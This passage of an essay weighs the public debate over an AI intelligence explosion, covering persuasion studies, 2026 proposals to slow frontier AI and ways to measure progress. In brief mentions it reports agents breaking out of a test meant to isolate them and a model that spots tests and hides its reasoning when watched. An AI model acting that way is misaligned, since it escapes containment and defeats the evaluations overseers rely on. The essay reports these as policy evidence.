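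Before 2016, nobody in these exchanges named an observation that would settle the matter in time to be useful. There was little to observe, because no AI system was doing AI research. Since then the dispute has moved from whether an intelligence explosion is possible to how large a measured effect is. Brown and Duguid doubted in 2000 that robots could learn, and Chollet called an explosion impossible in 2017. In 2024, Thorstad disputed only the growth that would follow human-level AI. By November 2026, Ord was disputing METR's estimate of how much progress at Anthropic had sped up.

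The sceptics in this sequence are different people, so it doesn't show them conceding one point after another. The other side's scenario has also changed, from a small project that overtakes the world within a week to large companies whose research is getting faster. Even METR's figure, a speed-up of 1.9, is far short of an explosion.

The newer questions are better, but fewer people can check the answers. Anyone can test Chalmers's argument by reading it carefully, while METR's estimate depends partly on records that Anthropic removed from the published report.

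### Rebutting the other side, mentioning it or misstating it

A writer can ignore opposing arguments, mention them without rebutting them, or rebut them. Daniel O'Keefe, who studies persuasion at Northwestern University, combined the results of experiments comparing these choices, and *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (2002) summarises his findings. In 42 studies, texts that rebutted the other side were slightly more persuasive than texts that ignored it, with a correlation of 0.08. In 65 studies, texts that only mentioned the other side were slightly less persuasive than texts that ignored it, with a correlation of −0.05.

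These effects are small. If half of all readers end up persuaded, a correlation of 0.08 means that the text with a rebuttal persuades 54% of its readers and the one-sided text 46%. On topics other than advertising, O'Keefe found that rebuttal also made a text more credible and the audience's education and initial opinion made little difference.

The effects of discussing the other side are also unreliable. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) pooled all 107 studies, with 20,111 participants, and found an average effect of almost exactly zero. It estimated that the correlation in a new study could plausibly fall anywhere from −0.28 to 0.27. Some of that spread arises because some messages rebutted opposing arguments while others only mentioned them, but the ranges were nearly always this inconclusive even under narrower conditions.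 Of the 30 message design choices reviewed, only two had a range that stayed above zero, and one of those was giving more evidence.

The direction of O'Keefe's result probably holds for essays about the singularity, since his evidence covers many topics. If so, Danaylov weakened his second list when he granted that many of the fears were legitimate and then left them unanswered. But these experiments measure only whether a text persuades people, which is useful to an advocate but doesn't show whether readers come away with a more accurate view, because a good rebuttal can persuade people of something false.

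Writers also misstate their opponents. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) sensibly sets out to examine each link in the argument for danger, from intelligence explosion to superintelligence to lethal misalignment. But he begins by saying that both "AI 2027" and Yudkowsky and Soares's book claim superintelligence will almost certainly destroy humanity or make it obsolete within a decade. The "AI 2027" team did not claim that degree of certainty, and Scott Alexander, one of its members, had told readers to treat the story as a fast scenario.

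In *(Mis)representing the Opposition and Rhetorical Success*, Younis (2026) tested whether such misstatements hurt a speaker. In three experiments, each with 200 people, participants read exchanges about which of two charities deserved a donation. The second speaker restated the first one's argument fairly, misstated it, or did not restate it at all. The second speaker's own argument for the other charity was the same in every version. On seven-point scales, participants rated speakers who misstated the opponent's argument about 0.4 points less trustworthy and their replies about 0.7 points less reasonable. Misstatement did not significantly change which charity participants preferred. A fair restatement had no significant advantage over no restatement.

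Participants had read the opponent's own words just before the distortion. Someone who reads only El Louadi's paper can't make that comparison and may never notice a distortion. Printing opposed texts together could therefore make misstating an opponent more damaging to the writer who does it, although Younis did not test that.

### Equal space for unequal evidence

The standard objection to presenting two sides comes from research on news about climate change. Imundo and Rapp ran three experiments in which people read arguments against the scientific consensus, either alone or beside the consensus view. Both versions led readers to underestimate how much experts agree, whether or not the dissenter was an expert. This did not happen when readers then saw a statement about the weight of the evidence, and some of their beliefs moved closer to the consensus. In an account by Northwestern University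 (2022), Rapp recommends that newsrooms add such reminders when they present both sides.

Printing a view probably makes it look more widely held, whatever the subject. An editor covering climate change can correct that impression by citing the 97% agreement among experts that researchers described to participants in *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, another climate experiment. This remedy is harder to apply to AI because AI researchers have no comparable agreement about catastrophe, as the survey by Grace and colleagues showed.

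An accurate note on expert opinion beside two opposing essays on AI would have to describe a range of views. This might help readers as much as a verdict does, but that is conjecture. The note would also depend on the exact question. If the essays debated whether machines can ever match people, the sceptic would get far more space than his share of expert support justifies. A pair on whether an intelligence explosion will follow would reflect the division among experts much more fairly.

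### What warnings do to readers

Some critics accept a catastrophe is possible but think talking about it draws attention away from harms AI already causes. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about existential danger, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. A control group read none.

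The alarming headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read them rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this result was borderline significant after correction for multiple tests and did not recur in the larger third experiment. In every group, people thought present harms more likely than existential ones.

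This is the best evidence on the question, and it is directly about AI, so it needs no analogy with climate change. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on the LessWrong forum, concludes from it that the distraction claim is untrue. That goes too far, because Hoes and Gilardi measured opinions just after people had read a few headlines. Legislatures have limited hours and foundations have limited budgets, so warnings could still take time or money from other problems even if nobody's opinion of those problems changed.

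Campaigners worry instead that warnings of extinction don't lead to action. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that people avoid thinking about death and find exponential growth hard to imagine. They say that messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raise concern more, and that tests with 1,063 respondents support this. Such results can help someone run a campaign, but they aren't evidence about whether extinction is likely. A reader who wants to know that should be wary of a text whose author chose its subject for its effect on readers.

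In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) studied people who heard the argument at length. In March 2026 Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. Of about 180 people who came, 89 completed surveys before and after. On average, they put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies proceeded largely unimpeded at 50.5% before the event and 56.9% after it.

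Most people did not change their answers, and newcomers changed theirs the most. Nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates, and none lowered them. Two of the ten who called themselves experts lowered their estimates, and none raised them. The sceptics in the joint study also barely changed theirs. One evening may have the most effect on people who have not yet formed a view.

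The study has serious weaknesses. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that the audience had chosen to attend a talk with a provocative title. The study also had no control group, and one of the researchers was the speaker. Although Kestin raised objections, nobody was there to defend them, so the format was closer to a text that rebuts its opponents than to a debate. Kestin and Soares take the audience's increased confidence, especially among newcomers, as a sign that people had really updated their beliefs, but hearing one advocate answer every objection could produce the same confidence even if he were wrong.

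At the Munk Debate, where both sides had advocates, the vote moved slightly the other way. Neither event shows which arguments are better.

### For and against paired essays

None of these experiments gave people two opposed essays about the singularity, so the case for and against that format rests partly on conjecture.

The most obvious merit of printing opposed texts together is that both sides get a fair hearing. The editor of Global Political Awakening had published only warnings, and reprinting Danaylov's second list at least showed readers that another view existed. Pairs also make comparison easy if both texts address the same points. Danaylov's readers could see that he had used nearly the same passage about turning planets into computers as a reason for fear and a reason for hope. And an author who knows that an opponent's essay will appear beside his own has a reason to avoid claims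 that the opponent can easily refute, a reason he lacks when he writes both texts himself.

The format's worst fault is that it suggests there are two camps. People disagree about whether the singularity will happen and how fast, harmful and controllable it would be. Even if each of these four questions had only two possible answers, there would be nine positions, one for people who think it won't happen and eight for people who think it will. LeCun and Mitchell shared a side in Toronto, although LeCun expected superhuman AI and Mitchell thought it was a long way off.

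A collection avoids this. In 2015 the website Edge.org asked nearly 200 public intellectuals what they thought about machines that think. *What to think about machines that think* (Bensinger, 2015) gathers excerpts from 32 of the essays, all by computer scientists and software engineers. Peter Norvig argued that many problems cannot be solved by intelligence, however fast it works. Daniel Hillis expected thinking machines to be ambitious and hungry for power. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan were more worried about giving machines decisions they were not intelligent enough to make.

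Thomas Dietterich's view would not fit either side of a pair of opposed texts. He thought an intelligence explosion required a system to experiment on the world, discover new ways to simplify hard problems, design new algorithms, and give its creations the autonomy and resources to repeat the process. He could not rule this out, but he saw danger only in the last step and thought engineers could easily prevent it by limiting resources. OpenAI's agents have since broken out of a test that was supposed to isolate them, so limiting what a system can reach is harder than he expected. His essay is still more useful than most because readers can learn from it which step to watch.

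The collection's drawbacks are that it runs to 541 pages and that its contributors answer an editor's question instead of one another. Paired texts often fail to answer each other too. In the exchange between Anissimov and Munkittrick, a reader had to supply one of the best points. The academic practice of inviting commentaries and printing the author's reply handles this better, because readers can easily see when the author ignores a strong objection.

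Giving both sides equal space is a smaller problem here than in climate reporting, but it is still a problem. When two essays are the same length, a claim supported by measurements can look no stronger than one supported by an anecdote. Adding evidence to the weaker essay, or admitting that there is none, would help readers more than changing the essays' lengths.

### Religion, marketing and other motives

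Many exchanges about the singularity turn from the claims to the people who make them. One common charge is that belief in the singularity is a religion. Scholars have studied the resemblance seriously. *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* (Geraci and Robinson, 2019) describes how Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec borrow the structure of Jewish and Christian prophecy. In their version, slow minds and mortal bodies hold people back, a glorious new world is coming, and the faithful will enter it by shedding their bodies and uploading their minds into computers.

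The comparison fits Kurzweil well but I. J. Good badly, since Good's argument depends only on a machine skilled at designing machines. It doesn't fit a graph of test scores at all. Even where it fits, it explains why an idea appeals to people without showing that the idea is false. Someone who notices that a forecast promises him immortality has good reason to check it again, as does someone comforted by a forecast that little will change.

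The other common charge is that warnings are marketing. In *Big bang, low bar* (2024), the philosopher Huw Price quotes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* which said that the spectre of an all-powerful machine "works to the advantage of tech firms" by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation. Price replies that people who give unwelcome warnings often face attacks on their character, and that decision-makers should ignore such attacks unless they affect the credibility of the advice.

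His example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. The night before its launch in 1986, engineers at the company that supplied the seals in its booster rockets argued for hours that it was too cold to fly. NASA officials said they were appalled by the advice, the company's managers overruled the engineers, and the seals failed. Nobody could have learned how the seals would behave in the cold by studying the engineers' motives.

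Financial interests also can't show which side is right, because they exist on both sides. A company may gain from making its product sound powerful, but LeCun worked for Meta when he called the threat ridiculous, and Meta would have gained from lighter regulation. Good warned of extermination in 1959, when there was no AI industry to promote.

Price argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less probable it has to be before people may ignore it. He suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in ten million flights, as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI. The median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.38%. That is 38,000 times Price's limit, so by his standard even the sceptics' estimates are too high to dismiss.

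This is compatible with Thorstad's view that the burden of proof is on anyone who predicts an intelligence explosion. Thorstad is discussing what people should believe, while Price is discussing what they may safely set aside. A person can think an explosion unlikely and still want somebody to study it. Neither principle is enough to decide whether to halt research, because that depends on how much a halt would reduce the risk and what would be given up.

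Motive matters when readers have to take someone's word, but they don't need to ask who profits from an argument or measurement they can check. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares when it removed evidence from METR's report. That is a reason to give its unpublished figures less weight, but not to doubt the scores of released models, which anyone can test.

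## What a useful public discussion of the next few years needs

The five checks help readers judge an exchange once it is over. People who are about to start one can avoid most of the same failures by settling a few things first:

- what each claim means, and by what date it should come true;
- how probable each side thinks each step of its argument is;
- which observations would count for the claim and which against it;
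- how outsiders will get the data, much of which is inside AI companies;
- what each side would do under each outcome.

Writers need to define their terms, or they can seem to contradict themselves. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that in November he wrote that AI was not yet capable of it. Both statements can be true, because the second was about *full* recursive self-improvement, in which an AI builds its successor with no human involved. Forecasts need dates just as much, because nobody can ever show that "AI will soon take over research" is wrong, while a forecast for 2027 can be checked in about a year.

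People need to choose beforehand which observations would decide the question, because almost any result has several plausible explanations afterwards. When METR reported that progress at Anthropic had sped up, Ord attributed it to a single jump from a larger training run, and Naam attributed it to the company catching up. If they had all said in the summer what they expected the next few models to score, those scores would have tested their views. The observations must also be ones that would change somebody's mind, which the joint study of sceptics and worried people measured when it scored cruxes.

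Outsiders need access to the companies' own records because the best evidence is there, and Anthropic removed much of it from METR's report. When each side states what action follows from its view, people can see whether the disagreement matters. If both sides would take the same precaution whatever the answer, they can take it and stop arguing.

### Nielsen's three probabilities

The physicist Michael Nielsen (2011), in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, showed how to give a probability for each step. He split Vinge's scenario into three events:

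- A: within 100 years, people build computers at least as intelligent as humans.
- B: those computers rapidly and repeatedly make themselves more intelligent.
- C: this transforms the world so much that it becomes unrecognisable.

Nielsen assumed that B can happen only if A does, and C only if B does. The probability of the singularity is then

p(C) = p(A) × p(B given A) × p(C given B)

He asked what range of values a reasonable person could defend for each factor, rather than arguing for particular values, and then calculated the range for the product.

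| | Widest reasonable range | Moderate range |
|---|---|---|
| p(A) | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| p(B given A) | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| p(C given B) | 0.2 to 0.9 | 0.3 to 0.8 |
| p(C) | 0.002 to 0.73 | 0.012 to 0.51 |

Nielsen set these limits out of humility. Someone who gives human-level AI a 1% chance is claiming to know a good deal about why it won't happen, and he thought nobody understood the brain or computer intelligence that well. He cited a 1960 experiment in which people who said they were completely certain they could spell a word got it right only 80% of the time. He found the lower end of the result, one chance in 500, the most striking. Reaching it requires taking an extreme position on every step, and it is still too high to ignore.

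The ranges are Nielsen's judgements, so their product can't settle whether the singularity is likely. The product also depends on how many steps he divides the argument into. If he had split event A into four steps and given each a probability of at most 0.9, the upper limit for A would have fallen from 0.9 to 0.66 without any new evidence.

The method is more useful for finding where two people disagree. Suppose both give 0.8 for A and 0.8 for C given B, but one gives 0.1 for B given A and the other gives 0.8. Their totals, 6% and 51%, differ only because they disagree about whether AI can keep improving itself, so they should discuss the returns to research rather than whether machines can think.

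### The proposals to slow down

The 2026 dispute over slowing frontier AI (the most capable systems) shows how much difference these requirements would make. It began in earnest when more than 1,300 employees of American AI companies signed an open letter asking the government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "pace" automated AI development. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Tim Fist and Saif Khan found three claims in the letter, any of which a person could accept while rejecting the next: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would be dangerous, and that having the option to slow down is a good way to deal with the danger.

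Amodei went further in September and said that companies must slow down. He said AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The attack on Hugging Face had also convinced him that a group of more capable agents with similar faults could do catastrophic damage. He worried that within six to 12 months such a group could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers, possibly causing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This warning is better than most because it gives a time frame, but it is about what agents *could* do, so a year without such an attack would not refute it.

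He proposed that each company give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were so weak that studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can teach researchers a great deal, and he believed that an extra year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the risk.

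Chan and 21 co-authors, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, published their paper later that month. Stan (2026) notes in *The window for action may close* that they wrote in a personal capacity. They do not call for an immediate slowdown. They want governments to consider requiring standard reports on how much research AI does and how fast it is progressing, and having outsiders test new systems before companies use them internally. They also want governments to develop ways to limit how much AI's abilities can increase within a given period, and to pause particular research in data centres.

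*The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, by the newsletter writer Alberto, reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all supported Amodei's essay. But Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk thought research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new abilities from the public. Withholding them would do little about an intelligence explosion, since companies use their newest systems for research before they sell them.

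According to Alberto, President Trump refused to slow down and said that "whoever wins AI wins". China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to curb Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. But the White House did agree with China on a hotline for reporting incidents, and Amodei says its voluntary accord with AI companies recommends steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) asked for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes the proposal's two most ambitious principles. A company that had trained a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next one, except for safety work. An agency could also block models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Amodei gives no values for those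 thresholds, although how much the law slowed companies down would depend on them.

Amodei's proposal drew criticism from both sides. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objected that Amodei wrote at length about aligning AI but didn't discuss aligning the officials who would have the power to stop it. Le Pogam also expected the largest companies, which can afford the most lawyers, to write the rules and shut out competitors. Chan and colleagues had raised a similar concern, that a government could slow down every company except its favourite.

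Others thought the proposal was too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Congressman Greg Casar, who wants to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control". He and Senator Bernie Sanders have introduced a bill that would outlaw superintelligent systems, pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules exist, and create an agency to oversee it.

### Would slowing only postpone an explosion?

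The economics writer Noah Smith made a different objection in November on his blog, Noahpinion. If AI can start an intelligence explosion once it reaches some level of ability, slower progress only delays the explosion. Halving the pace might move it from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037. He also thinks alignment research would immediately fall behind in an explosion, because the superintelligence would be doing the research and deciding on its own alignment.

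Only a complete halt would prevent an explosion, and Smith quotes Vinge's 1993 argument that a halt is impossible. Vinge wrote that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will", even if every government understood and feared the threat. He argued that each advance in automation gives such an economic, military or even artistic advantage that a country which bans it only ensures that someone else gets it first. Smith is slightly more hopeful because he thinks people could slow AI down if they were frightened enough.

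Competition explains much of what companies do. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) points out that, under OpenAI's safety rules, the company may relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards. But Vinge's argument assumes that whoever builds the machine benefits from it. If the machine would escape everyone's control, building it first is no advantage, and a government that believed this would want its rivals to stop more than it wanted to win. It would still need to know that they had stopped, which is why Chan and colleagues want governments to develop verification methods before they negotiate.

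Some critics of the AI race think China would be willing to talk. Leo McKee-Reid, who runs an AI safety company, told Common Dreams that China is also concerned about existential risk, and that giving up on an international agreement too early is "a loser attitude". Amodei relies more on America's lead, which he puts at six to 12 months at most, and on export controls that keep advanced chips out of China. A lead of that size leaves room for only a short delay.

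Smith and Amodei agree more than they seem to. Both expect a slowdown to gain a few years at most, but they disagree about whether alignment research done in those years would still be useful once an intelligence explosion began. Smith gives no evidence that it would be useless, and Amodei's hope that it would be useful is plausible. If the superintelligence is going to choose its successors' goals, the goals of the last system built by humans matter a great deal.

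The proposed waiting period also weakens Smith's objection, because it would limit the explosion itself. Suppose a new model takes three months to train. A company could produce four generations a year without the rule, and about two if it had to wait 90 days before each new model could work on the next. If better methods cut training to a week, the company could produce 52 generations a year without the rule but fewer than four with it. The rule would therefore have more effect as development sped up. Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei compares the rule to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, and that Anthropic already makes itself wait 14 days.

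The rule would apply only to models that are *much* more capable, so a company could improve a model in many small steps without triggering it. It also would not apply to developers in countries without such a law.

Smith also argues that an intelligence explosion may not be the main worry, because AI's rapid rise in mathematics happened without one. He observes that new technologies usually spread through an industry quickly once they become good enough to be worth buying. Even smooth progress in AI could therefore reach society as a series of shocks. He wrote in his introduction to Fist and Khan's article that he sees a substantial chance of AI designing viruses that kill most people within a decade or two.

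This argument exposes a gap in Nielsen's formula, which covers only transformations of the world caused by an explosion. Suppose p(A) is 0.8, p(B given A) is 0.3 and p(C given B) is 0.8. Nielsen's product is 19%. Suppose also that human-level AI would have a 50% chance of transforming the world without an explosion. That adds 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5, or 28%, for a total of 47%. Someone with these estimates should spend more effort preparing for steady progress than for an explosion, unless she thinks an explosion would be far more harmful.

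### The dispute as a table

No one in the debate has set out the argument in the form below. The middle columns give what each side should expect if it is right, and the last two columns are suggestions.

| Claim | 2027 if supporters of slowing are right | 2027 if their opponents are right | Deciding observation | Resulting action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is rapidly taking over AI research | AI reliably completes real research tasks of two hours or more without help | It still needs help with most tasks longer than half an hour | Counts of real tasks at several companies, checked by outsiders | Require a waiting period, or only continued reporting |
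| Extra time makes AI safer | Models trained after a delay exceed their authority less often, though they are more capable | They exceed it as often as before | The same unpublished tests before and after the delay | Extend the delay, or put the effort into other defences |
| Competitors will slow down too | Other leading companies postpone training or accept a wait | They use the time to catch up | Training dates confirmed by embedded evaluators | Continue voluntarily, or choose between a binding law and giving up |
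| A regulator would be fair | One set of thresholds binds every company that passes them | Exceptions favour large companies or the government's friends | Published decisions and the reasons for them | Extend the regulator's powers, or withdraw them |
| An explosion is the main danger | The worst incidents start with automated research inside companies | They start with models that anyone can use | Incident reports, sorted by origin | Concentrate on limiting research, or on preventing misuse |

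The top row is the easiest to make exact. According to Naam, OpenAI's models complete real tasks with 80% reliability when the tasks are about 16 minutes long. If that length doubled every 131 days, as it has in METR's tests, it would reach between two and three hours by the end of 2027. If AI's real research ability is hardly growing, it would stay below half an hour. Both sides could agree now that a length above two hours would start the waiting period, one below 30 minutes would not, and anything in between would mean another year of measurement. They would have to check the length every few months, because Kokotajlo's group expects the decisive events during 2027.

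There is already some evidence on competitors, but it is hard to interpret. Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker, but it must have begun training at least some of them before Anthropic announced the postponement. The row about regulators can't be settled in 2027 unless Congress passes a law first. The row about the main danger is the weakest, since a year of small incidents would be little evidence of where a catastrophe would begin.

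Probabilities show which of these rows matters most. Ruth gave an explosion that ends in catastrophe a 6% chance overall. Suppose she thinks competitors are 25% likely to join a slowdown, and that if they did, the extra time would cut the risk by a third. A slowdown would then lower her estimate by 0.06 × 0.25 × ⅓, or half a percentage point. If a law made competitors 75% likely to comply, the reduction would be 1.5 points. If Smith persuaded her that the extra research would be useless, the reduction would be zero in both cases. She should care more about the rows on safety and competitors than about whether the explosion comes in 2028 or 2030.

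Filling in the last column would also require people to say things they have so far left out. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei does not explain how he would find that out. Mowshowitz also wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every country. If Amodei would, his real objection to a pause is China, and evidence about whether compliance can be verified could change his mind. If he wouldn't, because he values the benefits of AI too highly, no treaty with China would change his position.

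### Asking people who are not experts

Rodriguez reports that two-thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast. An ordinary poll like this records what people think before they have heard the arguments and doesn't show what they would give up for a slower pace. Organisers can learn more by choosing a cross-section of the public and giving them information and time for discussion.

In October 2023, Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab surveyed 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States about chatbots, before and after they discussed the subject in small groups and questioned experts. Majorities accepted chatbots that behave like humans, as long as users are told. In early 2024, during its presidency of the Council of the European Union, Belgium brought together 60 randomly selected residents for three weekends to write recommendations on European AI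 policy.

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project tried a cheaper method, asking roughly 1,000 Americans what rules a chatbot should follow. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on one another's, without discussing them. The resulting rules overlapped by about half with Anthropic's own, and an experimental model trained on them showed less social bias in tests.

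None of these exercises asked how fast companies should develop AI. Members of the public are as well qualified as anyone to say how much risk is acceptable and what it is worth giving up to reduce it, though they can't be expected to estimate the returns to research, on which economists differ widely. Organisers could ask whether participants would accept a one-year delay in new medicines if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by half a percentage point, then repeat the question for 1.5 and five points. The answers would be useful whichever estimate turned out to be right.

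The briefing material would be the hardest part, because whoever writes it can steer the result. Both sides could write it together, as Kokotajlo's group and Narayanan and Kapoor did with their joint statement. Selecting participants at random would avoid a weakness of the study at Harvard, whose audience had chosen to attend. A second random group could take the surveys without the discussion, to show how much of any change came from the news.

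Both sides have reasons to want public deliberation. Amodei counts time for it among the benefits of a slowdown. Will Fithian, a Berkeley statistician quoted by Common Dreams, wants companies to stop training new frontier models immediately so that society can "deliberate broadly about how to proceed". He also wants democratic governments, rather than the industry, to set the agenda, so he would presumably object to a forum that an AI company paid for.

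### Gaming, secrecy and delay

Companies can game any indicator that triggers a restriction. Mowshowitz suspects that a determined company could game any specification for a risk report, and says that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California law while keeping another for its real decisions. A company could also stop just short of a threshold, and Anthropic's private estimate of its speed-up was just under the limit.

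The models may do the same. According to Rodriguez, testers found that GPT-6 Astra could tell it was being tested about half the time. When told that people were reading its reasoning, it wrote down much less of it. This is a serious problem for the table's safety row, because a model that recognises a test may behave well only until the test is over.

Using several indicators makes cheating harder. A company that under-reported how much research its AI does would also have to disguise what it spends on running AI, which its accountants record for other purposes. Evaluators could pick past research tasks at random and check whether a person or an AI did them, and compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in ordinary work. A company prepared to falsify its records could still cheat, but it would have to commit fraud rather than just choose flattering numbers.

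Disclosure may help competitors, as Anthropic argued when it withheld details from METR's report. Its agreement with evaluators is an attempt to manage that risk. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have office space and access to internal systems, but may not see customer data or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR may publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted material. Anthropic still chooses its evaluators, so sceptics would have little reason to trust the results unless a government or an independent body appointed the evaluators instead.

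The table needs less information than METR saw. Evaluators could announce that AI at a company had passed the two-hour mark without explaining how. Competitors would still learn that such progress was possible, and might spend more as a result. But they can already infer much of this from the models the company sells, and a government that knew nothing would be worse off than those competitors.

The strongest objection is that reaching agreement takes too long. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, a creature who needs a day to say hello. Kokotajlo's group and Narayanan and Kapoor took seven months to get from their two essays to a vague joint statement. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, people waiting for agreement about the singularity won't have it by then.

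But they need to agree only on what to record and what would follow from it, not on the singularity itself. Companies can start recording while the argument continues. Chan and colleagues recommend preparing measures in advance and activating them as evidence emerges, because an intelligence explosion would outpace ordinary lawmaking. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as saying that companies should set standards among themselves. Voluntary standards would be quicker than legislation, but they fail as soon as one important company refuses.

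Some measures don't require agreement about the risks. Fist and Khan favour steps that would do little harm if the risks proved exaggerated. Screening orders for synthetic DNA, which Narayanan and Kapoor support, is a good example, because it protects people whether a dangerous virus comes from a superintelligence, a terrorist with a chatbot or a careless laboratory. A long halt to AI research is at the other extreme, since it would delay every benefit and would be largely wasted if no intelligence explosion was coming. Mowshowitz suggests a sensible test for anything in between, which is that a plan should work whether or not the crucial events happen in 2027.
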